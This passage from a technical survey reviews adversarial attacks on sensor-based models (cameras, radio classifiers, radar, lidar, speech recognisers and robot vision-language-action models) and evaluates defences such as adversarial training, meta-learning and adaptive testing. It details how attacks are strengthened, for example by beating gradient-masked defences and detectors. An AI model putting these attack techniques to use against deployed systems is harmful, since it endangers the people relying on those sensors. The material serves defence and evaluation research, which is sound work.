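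Researchers have also studied alternatives to retraining as a defence against interference. In *Anti-ESIA*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied lost pixels and coloured stripes separately and explored a lightweight way to reduce the damage. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) presents a method that detects attacks by monitoring pixels shielded from light.

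### Training on fixed light patterns

Two studies of light shone onto objects show that testing on ready-made attack images can be misleading. These attacks are borderline cases of sensor-level attacks, because the light changes how the object looks rather than how the camera works. *Adversarial Neon Beam* (Hu, Shi and Li, 2022) simulated coloured spots of light on 50,000 photographs, using 27 colours for each, and trained a classifier on the resulting 1.35 million images.

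The trained classifier was more than 90% accurate for most of the colours. Hu and colleagues then reran their attack, letting it search for harmful spots on each image. It succeeded 70.7% of the time and needed 354 attempts on average, compared with 84.4% and 190 attempts against the original classifier. The number, size and brightness of the spots were the same as in training, so stronger light does not explain the attack's success.

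The same thing happened with simulated reflected light in *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022). Accuracy on prepared images exceeded 90%, but a new search for attacks still succeeded 69.4% of the time, down from 87.9%. The attack used slightly brighter light than the training did.

The two kinds of result are compatible. As with the laser settings discussed earlier, a few harmful patterns among many barely affect average accuracy, but an attacker who keeps searching can still find one. Training on random patterns slowed the search but did not remove most of the patterns it could find. Lu and colleagues, who also trained on random attacks, do not report a new search against their trained models.

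Gradient-based training is possible for robots, but the examples so far use digital attacks. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) trained OpenVLA's image-processing component to resist adversarial patches, which also improved its resistance to an earlier type of patch. *Sensor Adversarial Robustness Training for Robot Dogs under Perception Attacks*, a student poster by Manuel, Norton and colleagues, retrained a walking robot's controller on sensor readings altered by a single-step gradient attack. The robot then completed 92 of 100 navigation tasks under that attack.

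### A trained robot under a real lamp

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* tested a defence physically, with a real spotlight and trained models controlling a real robot arm. It found that a model trained on varied lighting had stopped using colour. A spotlight is not strictly a sensor-level attack.

The researchers compared two ways of varying the training images. The first changed saturation, brightness, contrast, sharpness and hue, the property that separates red from blue. The second, called ChromaGuard, made the same changes except to hue. They define the training objective using the changes that most increase the model's error, but pick changes at random instead to save computation.

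The experiments used a small robot model, SmolVLA, on two tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a red ball into a bin. In the second, it had to choose between a red and a blue ball of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, out of 40 per entry for the first task and 80 for the second.

| Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Choice by colour, normal light | Choice by colour, spotlight |
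|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All properties varied | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

Both methods protected the robot equally well when colour did not matter. When the task depended on colour, the model trained with changing hues performed worse than the untrained one even in normal light, and about 90% of its failures involved picking up the wrong ball. The cause is the same as with a perturbation set that is too large. If some training images show the red ball as blue while the word "red" stays in the instruction, the model learns to ignore colour.

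A benchmark cannot reveal this damage if its tasks can be solved without colour. In simulation, the model trained with all properties varied completed 89.8% of the Object tasks with colour images and 90.5% with grey ones. The standard model dropped from 89.4% to 10.0%. Repeating a test with grey images is an easy way to check whether a lighting defence has made a model ignore colour.

ChromaGuard's success is slightly surprising because its training images leave out the hue changes that a real coloured spotlight causes. They still protected the robot better than images that included those changes. The best training set here was the one that kept the information needed for the task.

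The benefit was smaller for a second model, pi0.5. On the task that required choosing by colour, ChromaGuard raised the model's success under the spotlight from 18.8% to 55.0%, but the model often confused the colours even in normal light without any defence. To choose the real spotlight, the researchers tried several candidates from simulation and kept the most effective. They kept its settings fixed during the trials and left changing lighting and attacks that adapt to the robot's behaviour for later work.

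## Does the training protect against attacks it did not include?

Adversarial training usually helps against attacks that use a new method to find the same kind of alteration. The protection fades as the signal gets stronger, and it often disappears when an attack changes the measurement in a different way. In several experiments, training against one kind of alteration made a model more vulnerable to another. Papers call all of these attacks "unseen" or "unforeseen", so a claim about unseen attacks is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what was new about them.

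### Five meanings of "unseen"

The forward model $y = g(x, a, c)$ helps to separate the meanings, because each of them changes a different part of it:

- A new search algorithm looks for the attacker's signal $a$ in the same set $\mathcal{A}$ and under the same conditions.
- A stronger signal exceeds the limits of $\mathcal{A}$ but reaches the sensor in the same way.
- A new channel, room or device changes the conditions $c$, or a fixed part of $g$ such as the lens.
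- A new physical mechanism replaces $g$. For example, a model trained against laser stripes may meet ultrasound blur.
- A different sensor supplies another kind of measurement. This matters for models that combine sensors, where training may cover attacks on the camera but not on the lidar.

A single test attack can differ from the training attacks in several ways. For example, an attacker in another building may use both a stronger transmitter and a different path to the receiver.

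### The linear example with a second channel

The classifier in the worked example had the weights $w = (1, 3)$ and a margin of 1. Through the channel $\mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.1)$, a signal of length 0.5 could lower its score by at most 0.474. Suppose the attacker moves and the channel becomes $H = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 0.9)$. Now $H'w = (0.1, 2.7)$, and the largest loss of score is

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.1^2 + 2.7^2} = 1.351$$

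The classifier now makes an error, although its weights and the attacker's power are the same as before. The second component of the received signal could not exceed 0.05 through the old channel, but it can reach 0.45 through the new one, and the classifier multiplies it by 3. Training with the old channel would have done little to reduce that weight.

The same classifier can illustrate the other meanings. The table's example of a new mechanism is interference that is assumed to enter the wires behind the channel, so nothing weakens it.

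| What is new | Largest loss of score | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.474 | Correct |
| Search algorithm | 0.474 | Correct |
| Signal with twice the amplitude | 0.949 | Correct |
| Channel | 1.351 | Wrong |
| Mechanism | 1.581 | Wrong |

A different sensor has no row because these weights apply only to these two measurements.

### Why a new search says little about a new mechanism

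Testing with a new search algorithm checks whether the search used in training was good enough. This is useful because the catastrophic overfitting in RF fingerprinting came from a search that was too weak. But every attack in such a test comes from the perturbation set used in training, so the test doesn't measure robustness to alterations outside that set. For example, the linear classifier would withstand attacks found by any new search algorithm in this set but still fail when the channel changes.

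In *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) report an image classifier's results on several kinds of test. They trained the classifier on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel to change by up to 10 steps out of 255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, limit of 8 | 53.4% |
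| Modified search, limit of 8 | 52.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, limit of 16 | 27.2% |
| Changed colours | 58.9% |
| Small shifts of pixels, which warp the image | 16.2% |
| Changes limited by their effect on another network's features | 0.3% |

The modified search, which follows the gradient itself instead of only its signs, lowered the classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point. Doubling the limit from 8 to 16 lowered it by 26 points. The three attacks in the last rows alter images in other ways, and accuracy against them ranged from 58.9% to almost zero, which could not have been predicted from the small loss under the modified search.

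Which defence generalises better can also depend on what counts as a new attack. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares adversarial training with purification, which cleans an image before the classifier receives it. Adversarial training generalised better across search algorithms that obeyed the same limit on changes to the image, but purification generalised better when the type of limit changed.

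Some papers nevertheless describe a new search algorithm as a new kind of attack. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) trains a few extra inputs to an image model against projected gradient descent and tests the result with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs rose from 1.8% to 60.1% for one large model and from 0.5% to 29.5% for a small one. The paper concludes that the defence generalises to different kinds of attack, but the test mainly shows that the defence works against more than one search algorithm. The attacks also seem to have targeted the original models, so attacks computed on the defended models might succeed more often.

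### How protection fades with strength

An attacker can often increase the power, so a defender needs to know how a model performs against attacks stronger than those it was trained on. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained each image classifier at one limit on attack strength and tested it at others. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with limits in units of 1/255 of the pixel range.

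| Limit in training | No attack | Attack limit 2 | Attack limit 4 | Attack limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 95.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Random | 87.6% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% |

Training at a limit of 2 still gave useful protection against attacks at a limit of 8. It scored 14 points lower than training at 8, but far higher than no adversarial training. Training with random limits was a good compromise. Compared with training at 8, it scored 3.5 points higher on normal images and 3.9 points lower under the strongest attack.

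Hou and Liu also propose a network that takes the attack's strength as an extra input and adjusts its internal features to match. It scored 93.9% on normal images and 45.2% at a limit of 8, better than any single row of the table. A real system would have to estimate the attack's strength, although Hou and Liu report that the network still works with a wrong value. The method did less well with a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. Its accuracy there was 21.8% at a limit of 8, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that limit.

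### A theory of unforeseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when protection against a known attack should extend to an unknown one. They define a threat model $N$ as a rule that gives, for each input $x$, the set $N(x)$ of inputs the attacker can turn it into, including $x$ itself. For a model $f$, the expected loss under the worst attack is

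$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

where $y$ is again the correct label. The defender trains against a source threat model $S$, and the attacker uses a target threat model $T$. If $T$ lies within $S$, the attack is foreseen, and its loss can't exceed $L_S(f)$. The attack is unforeseen if $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more.

A new search therefore counts as a foreseen attack, but a stronger signal is unforeseen. A new channel or mechanism usually produces a set that neither contains $S$ nor lies within it, but the theory still applies if $T$ is the union of the old and new sets. The theory does not directly cover a different sensor, because that sensor's measurements are not alterations of the same input.

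The loss that the defender can measure in training is $\hat L_S(f)$, an average over the training data. Dai and colleagues split the difference between this and the loss in use into two parts:

$$L_T(f) - \hat L_S(f) = \big[L_T(f) - L_S(f)\big] + \big[L_S(f) - \hat L_S(f)\big]$$

The second bracket is the usual gap between training data and new data. The first comes from the new attack. To bound it, they treat the model as a feature extractor $h$ followed by a final classifier, and measure how far an attack can move the features:

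$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2\Big]$$

They call this quantity the variation. If the final classifier's output changes at most $\sigma$ times as fast as the features, and the loss at most $\rho$ times as fast as the output, then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h, T)$$

The bound holds because the worst inputs in $S$ and $T$ both belong to $T$, so their features can differ by no more than the variation. But the defender doesn't know $T$ and can't calculate $V(h,T)$. The theory therefore needs an assumption that links known and unknown attacks. Dai and colleagues assume that an expansion function $s$ exists, such that

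$$V(h, T) \le s\big(V(h, S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor that the model could learn. The function must increase with the variation and approach zero as the variation does. Under this assumption, keeping the variation small for known attacks also limits it for unknown ones.

In the linear example, the score can serve as the only feature. The variation, which is twice the largest loss of score, is 0.949 for the first channel and 2.702 when the attacker can use either. The second channel transmits each component at most nine times as strongly as the first, so $s(v) = 9v$ works for any weights.

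If the first channel had blocked the second component completely, no expansion function would exist, because a classifier that relied only on that component would show no variation in training, yet a new channel could change its score freely. A new mechanism can create the same problem by altering a part of the measurement that no training attack could affect.

Even when an expansion function exists, the guarantee can be weak. Suppose training removes the weight of 1 and keeps the weight of 3. The largest loss through the first channel falls from 0.474 to 0.150, and the guaranteed limit on the loss through the second falls from 4.27 to 1.35. But the actual loss through the second channel stays at almost exactly 1.35, so training has improved the guarantee without making the classifier safer against attacks through that channel.

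### Training with the variation penalty

Dai and colleagues turn the theory into a training method by adding the variation to the usual objective. For each training example, the model minimises

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(f(x'), y) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x)} \lVert h(x') - h(x'') \rVert_2$$

The second search is for the two permitted alterations whose features are farthest apart. This penalises large changes in the features even when the model's answer stays correct, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

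The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. An energy limit caps the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. For the last two columns, the attacker may also use the training attack. The last column counts an image as correct only if the classifier resists every attack tested, including warping, colour changes and attacks with looser versions of both limits.

| Limit in training | Penalty | No attack | Training attack | Warping | All attacks |
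|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Energy | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| Per pixel | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Per pixel | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The penalty helped a lot against warping without reducing accuracy under the training attack. But an attacker who could choose among all the attacks still succeeded on more than 87% of images, and one of the two networks lost about 10 points of accuracy on normal images.

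It is unclear whether the assumption holds for neural networks. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for certain linear models under limits like these. For neural networks, they measured the variation of 315 saved copies for each source threat model and could draw a fairly flat line above all the points. These tests covered only energy and per-pixel limits, and another network could still lie above the line. Dai and colleagues also warn that their bounds can be loose.

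A later study led by the same researcher, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025), removes one restriction. It bounds the difference in loss between any two attacks, even if neither attack's set contains the other's. The bound adds the distances that the two attacks can move the model's outputs, plus a term that shrinks with more data. A defender still can't calculate the bound in advance, because one of those distances depends on the new attack.

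In practice, they suggest updating the model whenever someone discovers a new attack. Ordinary further training on the new attack weakens protection against earlier ones, so they penalise how far the outputs move when the input is perturbed, both in the original training and in each update. In a sequence of energy-limited, warping and colour attacks, this penalty raised accuracy under the worst of the attacks by 5.48%. Using random noise as the perturbation takes less computation and helped in the original training, but the updates needed the penalty based on adversarial search.

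### When one kind of training harms another

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained classifiers on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and tested them with 32 attacks of five types, including elastic deformation, which warps the image. Training against strong elastic deformations generally made a classifier more accurate against them but less accurate against every other type of attack.

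A second study, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), used six attacks that were absent from the main training runs, including simulated fog, snow and changes to compressed image data. It scores a classifier against each attack by comparing the classifier's accuracy with the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. A score of 100 means the two accuracies are equal. The table shows the results as the per-pixel limit in training increased.

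| Per-pixel limit in training | Accuracy without attack | Score, per-pixel attacks | Score, energy-limited attacks | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Raising the limit to 4 made the classifier more robust to all kinds of attack. Raising it from 4 to 16 made the classifier more robust to per-pixel attacks but less robust to the others, so a researcher who tested only per-pixel attacks would have chosen the wrong limit.

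A general loss of accuracy does not explain the decline, because training with a high energy limit reduced accuracy on normal images even further, to 68.3%, but gave an average score of 50.5 on the six other attacks. Kang and colleagues suggest that training with large per-pixel limits makes the model fit that kind of change too closely.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, extended the comparison to 21 attacks. They began with a classifier that was already robust to per-pixel attacks, trained it briefly on one attack at a time and measured how its robustness to the others changed. Training on size-limited attacks improved robustness to most of the others, such as blur, fog and distorted textures, but training on most of those others tended to reduce robustness to size-limited attacks. The changes across all combinations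 added up to a net loss of robustness.

The starting point may partly explain this asymmetry, because a classifier already trained on per-pixel attacks has more of that kind of robustness to lose. Repeating the experiment from an ordinary classifier would be a fairer comparison. However, a similar conflict appeared in radar, where training on added reflections made the classifier more vulnerable to pixel changes.

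### Training on several kinds at once

A defender who expects several kinds of attack can include them all. With perturbation sets $\mathcal{S}_1, \dots, \mathcal{S}_K$, training can minimise either the worst loss or the average loss:

$$\max_{k}\,\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

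The worst-case version matches an attacker who can choose the kind of attack. Both versions need a separate search for each kind, so ten kinds take about ten times as much search computation as one.

Protection against the kinds of attack included in training does not necessarily extend to other kinds. In Kang and colleagues' second study, adding per-pixel attacks to training on energy-limited attacks raised the best average score on the six other attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9 and doubled the computation. Similarly, Azizmalayeri and Rohban found that a classifier trained on attacks under three kinds of size limit averaged 46.9% accuracy on seven kinds of alteration left out of training, compared with 47.7% for one trained on energy-limited attacks.

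Recent work mainly reduces the computation needed for joint training or balances it better across attacks. Wang and colleagues choose one attack per training step, favouring attacks that have recently improved robustness to themselves and to others, while still trying the rest often enough. They report better overall robustness than earlier methods, with little computation. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the model's weights. It reports the best accuracy so far against an attacker who can choose among three kinds of limit on the size of an alteration. The test does not include alterations such as fog or warping.

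Azizmalayeri and Rohban change the search used in training. It maximises the loss minus a penalty on the size of the alteration, instead of setting a fixed limit on that size. Inputs that the classifier handles easily therefore receive larger alterations, and inputs it already gets wrong receive hardly any. The resulting classifier averaged 55.4% on the seven alterations left out of training, compared with 49.4% for the next best method.

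This average leaves out the attack that limits changes by their effect on another network's features, under which the classifier was only 1.5% accurate. Azizmalayeri and Rohban excluded it because a rival method, unlike theirs, was trained on a version of it. An attacker who knew about this weakness would have no reason to use any of the other seven attacks.

### Meta-learning for radio signals

*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* reports the most ambitious test on sensor data, combining new attacks with a change of dataset in modulation classification. The researchers used five attack algorithms: single-step gradients, projected gradient descent, a version with momentum, a search for the smallest successful perturbation, and a method that builds one perturbation for all signals. They computed each attack on eleven substitute networks, since the assumed attacker has no access to the real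 classifier. They trained on 50 of the 55 pairs of algorithm and network and held out the other five.

Each round of their meta-learning method works as follows:

1. Pick an attack algorithm and a substitute network, compute perturbations, add them to the signals, and divide the attacked signals into two groups.
2. Make a temporary copy of the classifier and train it for a few steps on the first group.
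3. Measure the copy's loss on the second group, and adjust the original weights so that a copy trained in this way would do better.

Ordinary adversarial training optimizes a model's weights to work on the training attacks without further training, whereas meta-learning optimizes them as a starting point from which the model can learn any of those attacks from a few examples.

The classifier was trained on RML2016.10a, which Kim and colleagues also used. The tests used RML2018.01a, which has a more difficult simulated channel, and included only the seven modulation types found in both datasets. An earlier version of the method kept the channel and noise conditions the same.

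Before the final test, the classifier could be adapted using five or ten labelled signals of each type, which a real receiver might obtain from known pilot transmissions. One method simply continued training on these signals. The other, domain adaptation, also used unlabelled signals from the new dataset. It trains a second network to predict which dataset a signal came from, using the classifier's features, and trains the classifier to produce features that prevent this but still identify the modulation. The table shows the share of signals misclassified under the held-out attacks.

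| First stage of training | No adaptation | Further training, 5 signals per type | Domain adaptation, 5 signals per type | Further training, 10 signals per type | Domain adaptation, 10 signals per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Normal signals | 79.6% | 69.1% | 62.4% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
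| Meta-learning | 53.6% | 50.5% | 46.5% | 45.2% | 39.1% |

Random guessing among seven types gives an error rate of 85.7%. Meta-learning without adaptation did slightly better than adversarial training followed by domain adaptation with five signals per type. To reach about the same accuracy with domain adaptation, meta-learning needed five labelled signals per type, while adversarial training needed 15 and normal training needed 26. The first stage of meta-learning took 610 seconds, compared with 420 for adversarial training, but its adaptation was faster.

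The test attacks were only partly new. They were new combinations of algorithms and network designs already used in training, computed on substitutes retrained with the new data. The paper doesn't name the five held-out pairs, but each algorithm belongs to 11 pairs, so every algorithm still appeared in training. All the test attacks added a small perturbation to the samples of the signal, as the training attacks did. The paper also doesn't give the attack strength, so we can't draw any conclusion about stronger signals.

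The new dataset tests a new channel only for the legitimate signal, because the researchers added the perturbations directly to the received signals without passing them through a channel. They also report no error rates on the new dataset without an attack, so meta-learning may have helped mainly with the change of dataset rather than with the attacks.

The attacks were no longer strictly unseen after adaptation because, according to the description of the method, the labelled signals used for adaptation already contain the attacker's perturbations. Only the column without adaptation therefore shows performance against unseen attacks. In that column, the error was about 12 percentage points lower with meta-learning than with adversarial training.

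### What the sensor studies tested

The table below sorts the main training experiments from the earlier sections by the five meanings. "Helped" means a clear gain over a model without the training, "partly" means a smaller or inconsistent gain, and "no" means little or no gain. A dash means the study did not test that meaning on a trained model.

Most of the successes involve new searches. The entries for new mechanisms mostly compare two digital alterations, such as added noise and removed frequencies, which only stand in for physical mechanisms. The exception is the robot that trained on edited colours and then worked under a real spotlight, though the spotlight lit the scene and did not attack the camera itself. None of these studies trained a model against one physical signal, such as laser light, and then tested it against another, such as ultrasound.

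| Training | New search | Stronger signal | New channel, room or device | New mechanism | Different sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, generator that knows the channel (Sinha and Soysal) | Helped | – | – | – | – |
| Radio, gradient attacks without a channel (Sinha and Soysal) | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| Radio, one of two generators (Nan and colleagues) | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Radio, 50 attack pairs (*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*) | Helped, tested together with new channel | – | Helped, tested together with new search | – | – |
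| RF fingerprinting (Yuan and Sahay) | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Wi-Fi sensing (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes) | – | Gain unknown | – | – | – |
| Ultra-wideband radar (Guesmi and Alouani) | – | No | Partly | – | – |
| Radar images, pixel changes (Peng and colleagues) | – | – | – | No | – |
| Radar images, added reflections (Peng and colleagues) | – | – | – | Harmed | – |
| Speaker recognition (Chen and colleagues) | Helped | Partly | – | No | – |
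| Speech recognition, adapted public models (Nafez and colleagues) | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Speech recognition, waveform attacks (Liao and colleagues) | Helped | – | – | No | – |
| Lidar, objects on car roofs (Tu and colleagues) | Helped | – | – | – | – |
| Lidar and camera, attacks on one of them (Wang and colleagues) | – | – | – | – | Mostly harmed |
| Camera, simulated interference (Zhang and colleagues) | – | – | – | – | – |
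| Camera, coloured light (Hu and colleagues) | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Robot cameras, six simulated attacks (Lu and colleagues) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Robot camera, edited colours (*Lights, Camera, Malfunction*) | – | – | – | Helped | – |

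## How should a claimed gain be tested?

A convincing test searches for new attacks against the trained model and then tries some of them on real hardware. Replaying the attacks that fooled the untrained model takes much less work, but it can make the training look far better than it is, because training may only have changed which attacks work.

The linear classifier is an extreme example. With weights (1, 3) and a margin of 1, the worst edit of length 0.5 was (0.158, 0.474), which lowered the score by 1.581 (again omitting minus signs). Suppose training changes the weights to (3, −1) and leaves the margin at 1. The old edit now changes the score by 3 × 0.158 − 0.474 = 0, so a replay test would show perfect robustness. But an edit of the same length along (3, −1) lowers the score by 1.581, so the classifier is no safer than before.

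Even a newly computed attack can fail to account properly for how a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested a defence that blends each image with random other images before classifying it. Attacks that ignored the blending left the classifier 63.4% accurate. The defence's designers had also tried an adaptive attack that averaged the results of several complete attacks, which left it about 57% accurate. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over random blends at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% without any blending.

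### Building an adaptive test

An adaptive test runs the same kind of search as the training loop, usually with more steps, but with the model's weights fixed. The search has to pass through everything between the attacker's signal and the final answer, including any filter or detector the defender has added.

Researchers don't always attack every part of a defence when they test it. One defence for modulation classifiers combined adversarial training with an autoencoder, a network that tries to reproduce its input and flags signals that it reproduces badly. The original test attacked only the classifier. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* rebuilt the attack to defeat both parts. Each step of the new attack pushes the classifier towards an error and, once it makes one, changes the signal so that the autoencoder stops flagging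 it. The paper also set both defences it compared to reject 10% of normal signals, since a detector that rejects more signals will look safer.

Some stages have no useful gradient, such as the rounding in an analog-to-digital converter. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends using the real stage in the forward pass and a smooth approximation only in the backward pass. For rounding, the attack can pass the gradient through unchanged. Using the approximation in both directions made some attacks many times weaker and others completely ineffective.

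As in training, the search for an attack should average over echoes and delays that the attacker can't know. The test should then use new echoes and delays, because an attack can overfit to the rooms or channels used in the search.

The attack's search settings also affect the measured accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a group of image classifiers trained to give varied predictions, which had seemed 48% accurate under attack. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack without raising the perturbation limit.

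| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| Second attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Second attack repeated | 0% |

The second attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original. The designers had used several attacks themselves, but three were close variants of the same gradient search, so they tended to fail together.

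At least one attack should use no gradients. It can try changes, observe the model's output and keep those that strengthen the attack, like the genetic algorithm that reshaped objects on car roofs.

Testers also have to state what the attacker knows. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed attacks on image classifiers and found that knowledge of the model helps attackers most, but that attackers without it did almost as well when they knew enough about the training data or process. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a poor reason to skip testing against an attacker with full knowledge.

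### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when following them doesn't lead to nearby inputs that would fool it. Those inputs still exist but are harder to compute. "Obfuscated Gradients" describes three causes: stages without a usable derivative, randomness in the model, and long calculations in which the gradient shrinks or grows out of control. The simulated 5G receivers, with their ten rounds of decoding, had the third problem.

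The paper examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masking. Its attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. It also lists signs that a test may be suffering from masking:

- One gradient step does more damage than many.
- An attack without gradients beats one that uses them.
- An attack with no limit on its size still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds harmful inputs that the gradient search misses.
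- A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

The RF fingerprinting model trained on single-step attacks showed the last of these signs. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found evidence of gradient masking in two image defences: gradient-free attacks did more damage than a standard gradient-based test.

One speech defence transcribes part of a recording and checks whether the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. Its designers' attack could not always fool the check, even with no limit on loudness, which showed that their test was weak. Tramèr and colleagues used nearly the same attack and succeeded every time. Their median attack had to change samples by up to 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended model, so the defence added very little protection.

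This sign can mislead when the attack has physical limits, because a laser confined to a narrow angle can fail at any power. The tester can check the search by removing the physical limits and editing the model's input directly. If the attack still fails on some inputs, the search is faulty.

"Obfuscated Gradients" found no gradient masking in adversarial training with projected gradient descent. That is a good reason to trust this method more than most defences, but the finding doesn't extend to training on single-step attacks or on a library of recordings.

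A more recent case shows that a standard set of attacks can miss masking. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested an image classifier that combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. The classifier was 61.8% accurate under AutoAttack, the standard set. They then replaced its unusual voting rule with a plain average, searched for attacks on this simpler model and applied them to the original. When they also used more attack steps and averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to 11.3%.

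To test an attack itself, the tester retrains the model's last layer to guarantee a harmful input near every image, then checks whether the attack finds it. The original attack passed this test only 60% of the time. The same test would work for a sensor if the tester placed the harmful inputs within the attacker's physical limits.

An attack can also look stronger than it is if its perturbations exceed the allowed limit. In the first version of one study, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations grew to as much as ten times the limit. The researchers now save the finished images and test them with a separate program. In a sensor study, such a program should also check the power and bandwidth of the transmitted signal.

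### Simulated rooms and a real office

Even a thorough search only finds attacks that work in the simulator. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) measured how much difference this can make in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*. They altered 50 speech recordings to make a speech recogniser output one of four chosen sentences. Two of their attacks searched over simulated rooms, using eight newly generated room impulse responses at each step, plus random delays and background noise.

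They then played each recording ten times in a small, fairly quiet office, with the microphone 50 cm from the loudspeaker. The table shows word error rates measured against the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means the attack worked.

| Attack | Simulated rooms | Real office |
|---|---|---|
| No rooms in the search | 100% | 99.0% |
| No rooms, hidden from human hearing | 100% | 99.95% |
| Simulated rooms | 36.5% | 94.8% |
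| Simulated rooms, hidden from human hearing | 26.4% | 97.4% |

One published table seems to have swapped two of the office results, so the values here follow the paper's text and a second table. None of the attacks produced the exact sentence in the office. At 3 metres, the error rate of the attack that searched over simulated rooms rose to 99.0%.

Ettenhofer and colleagues suggest that the simulation left out relevant effects, possibly those of the loudspeaker and microphone. The range of rooms also mattered. For one sentence, limiting the search to rooms that echoed for about as long as the office lowered the error rate from 95.0% to 74.8%, and 8.4% of attempts produced the exact sentence. Even in simulation, attacks built with 32 fixed room responses produced the exact sentence only 14% to 18% of the time, compared with 86% for those built with new responses at each step.

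Liao and colleagues' altered speech, which did not have to produce a chosen sentence, still worked after playback. However, they tested it only at a fixed volume with the phones facing the loudspeaker, and left other rooms and distances to later work. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), most research on voice attacks remains digital, and attacks that account for room echoes often weaken in realistic conditions.

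A model trained on these simulated attacks might lose accuracy on normal speech while learning to resist perturbations that barely work in that office. It might also remain vulnerable to attacks that work there but that the simulator cannot produce. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) tries to reduce this mismatch with a neural network that predicts how a recording will sound after playback and re-recording. Adversarial training could use such a network as its forward model, but only for the kinds of room and device the network was trained on.

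### Lidar spoofing at driving speed

Lidar simulators can omit real attacks and include impractical ones. The ATLAS benchmark simulates removal attacks by deleting points, which leaves a gap. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), one of the most effective real attacks overwhelms the receiver and leaves nearly random points instead. A detector trained only on gaps would never have seen this pattern. To make a phantom object appear in a chosen place, an attacker must know the sensor's scan timing, which many newer sensors randomise. Training a detector for such a sensor on carefully placed phantoms may prepare it for an attack that nobody can carry out.

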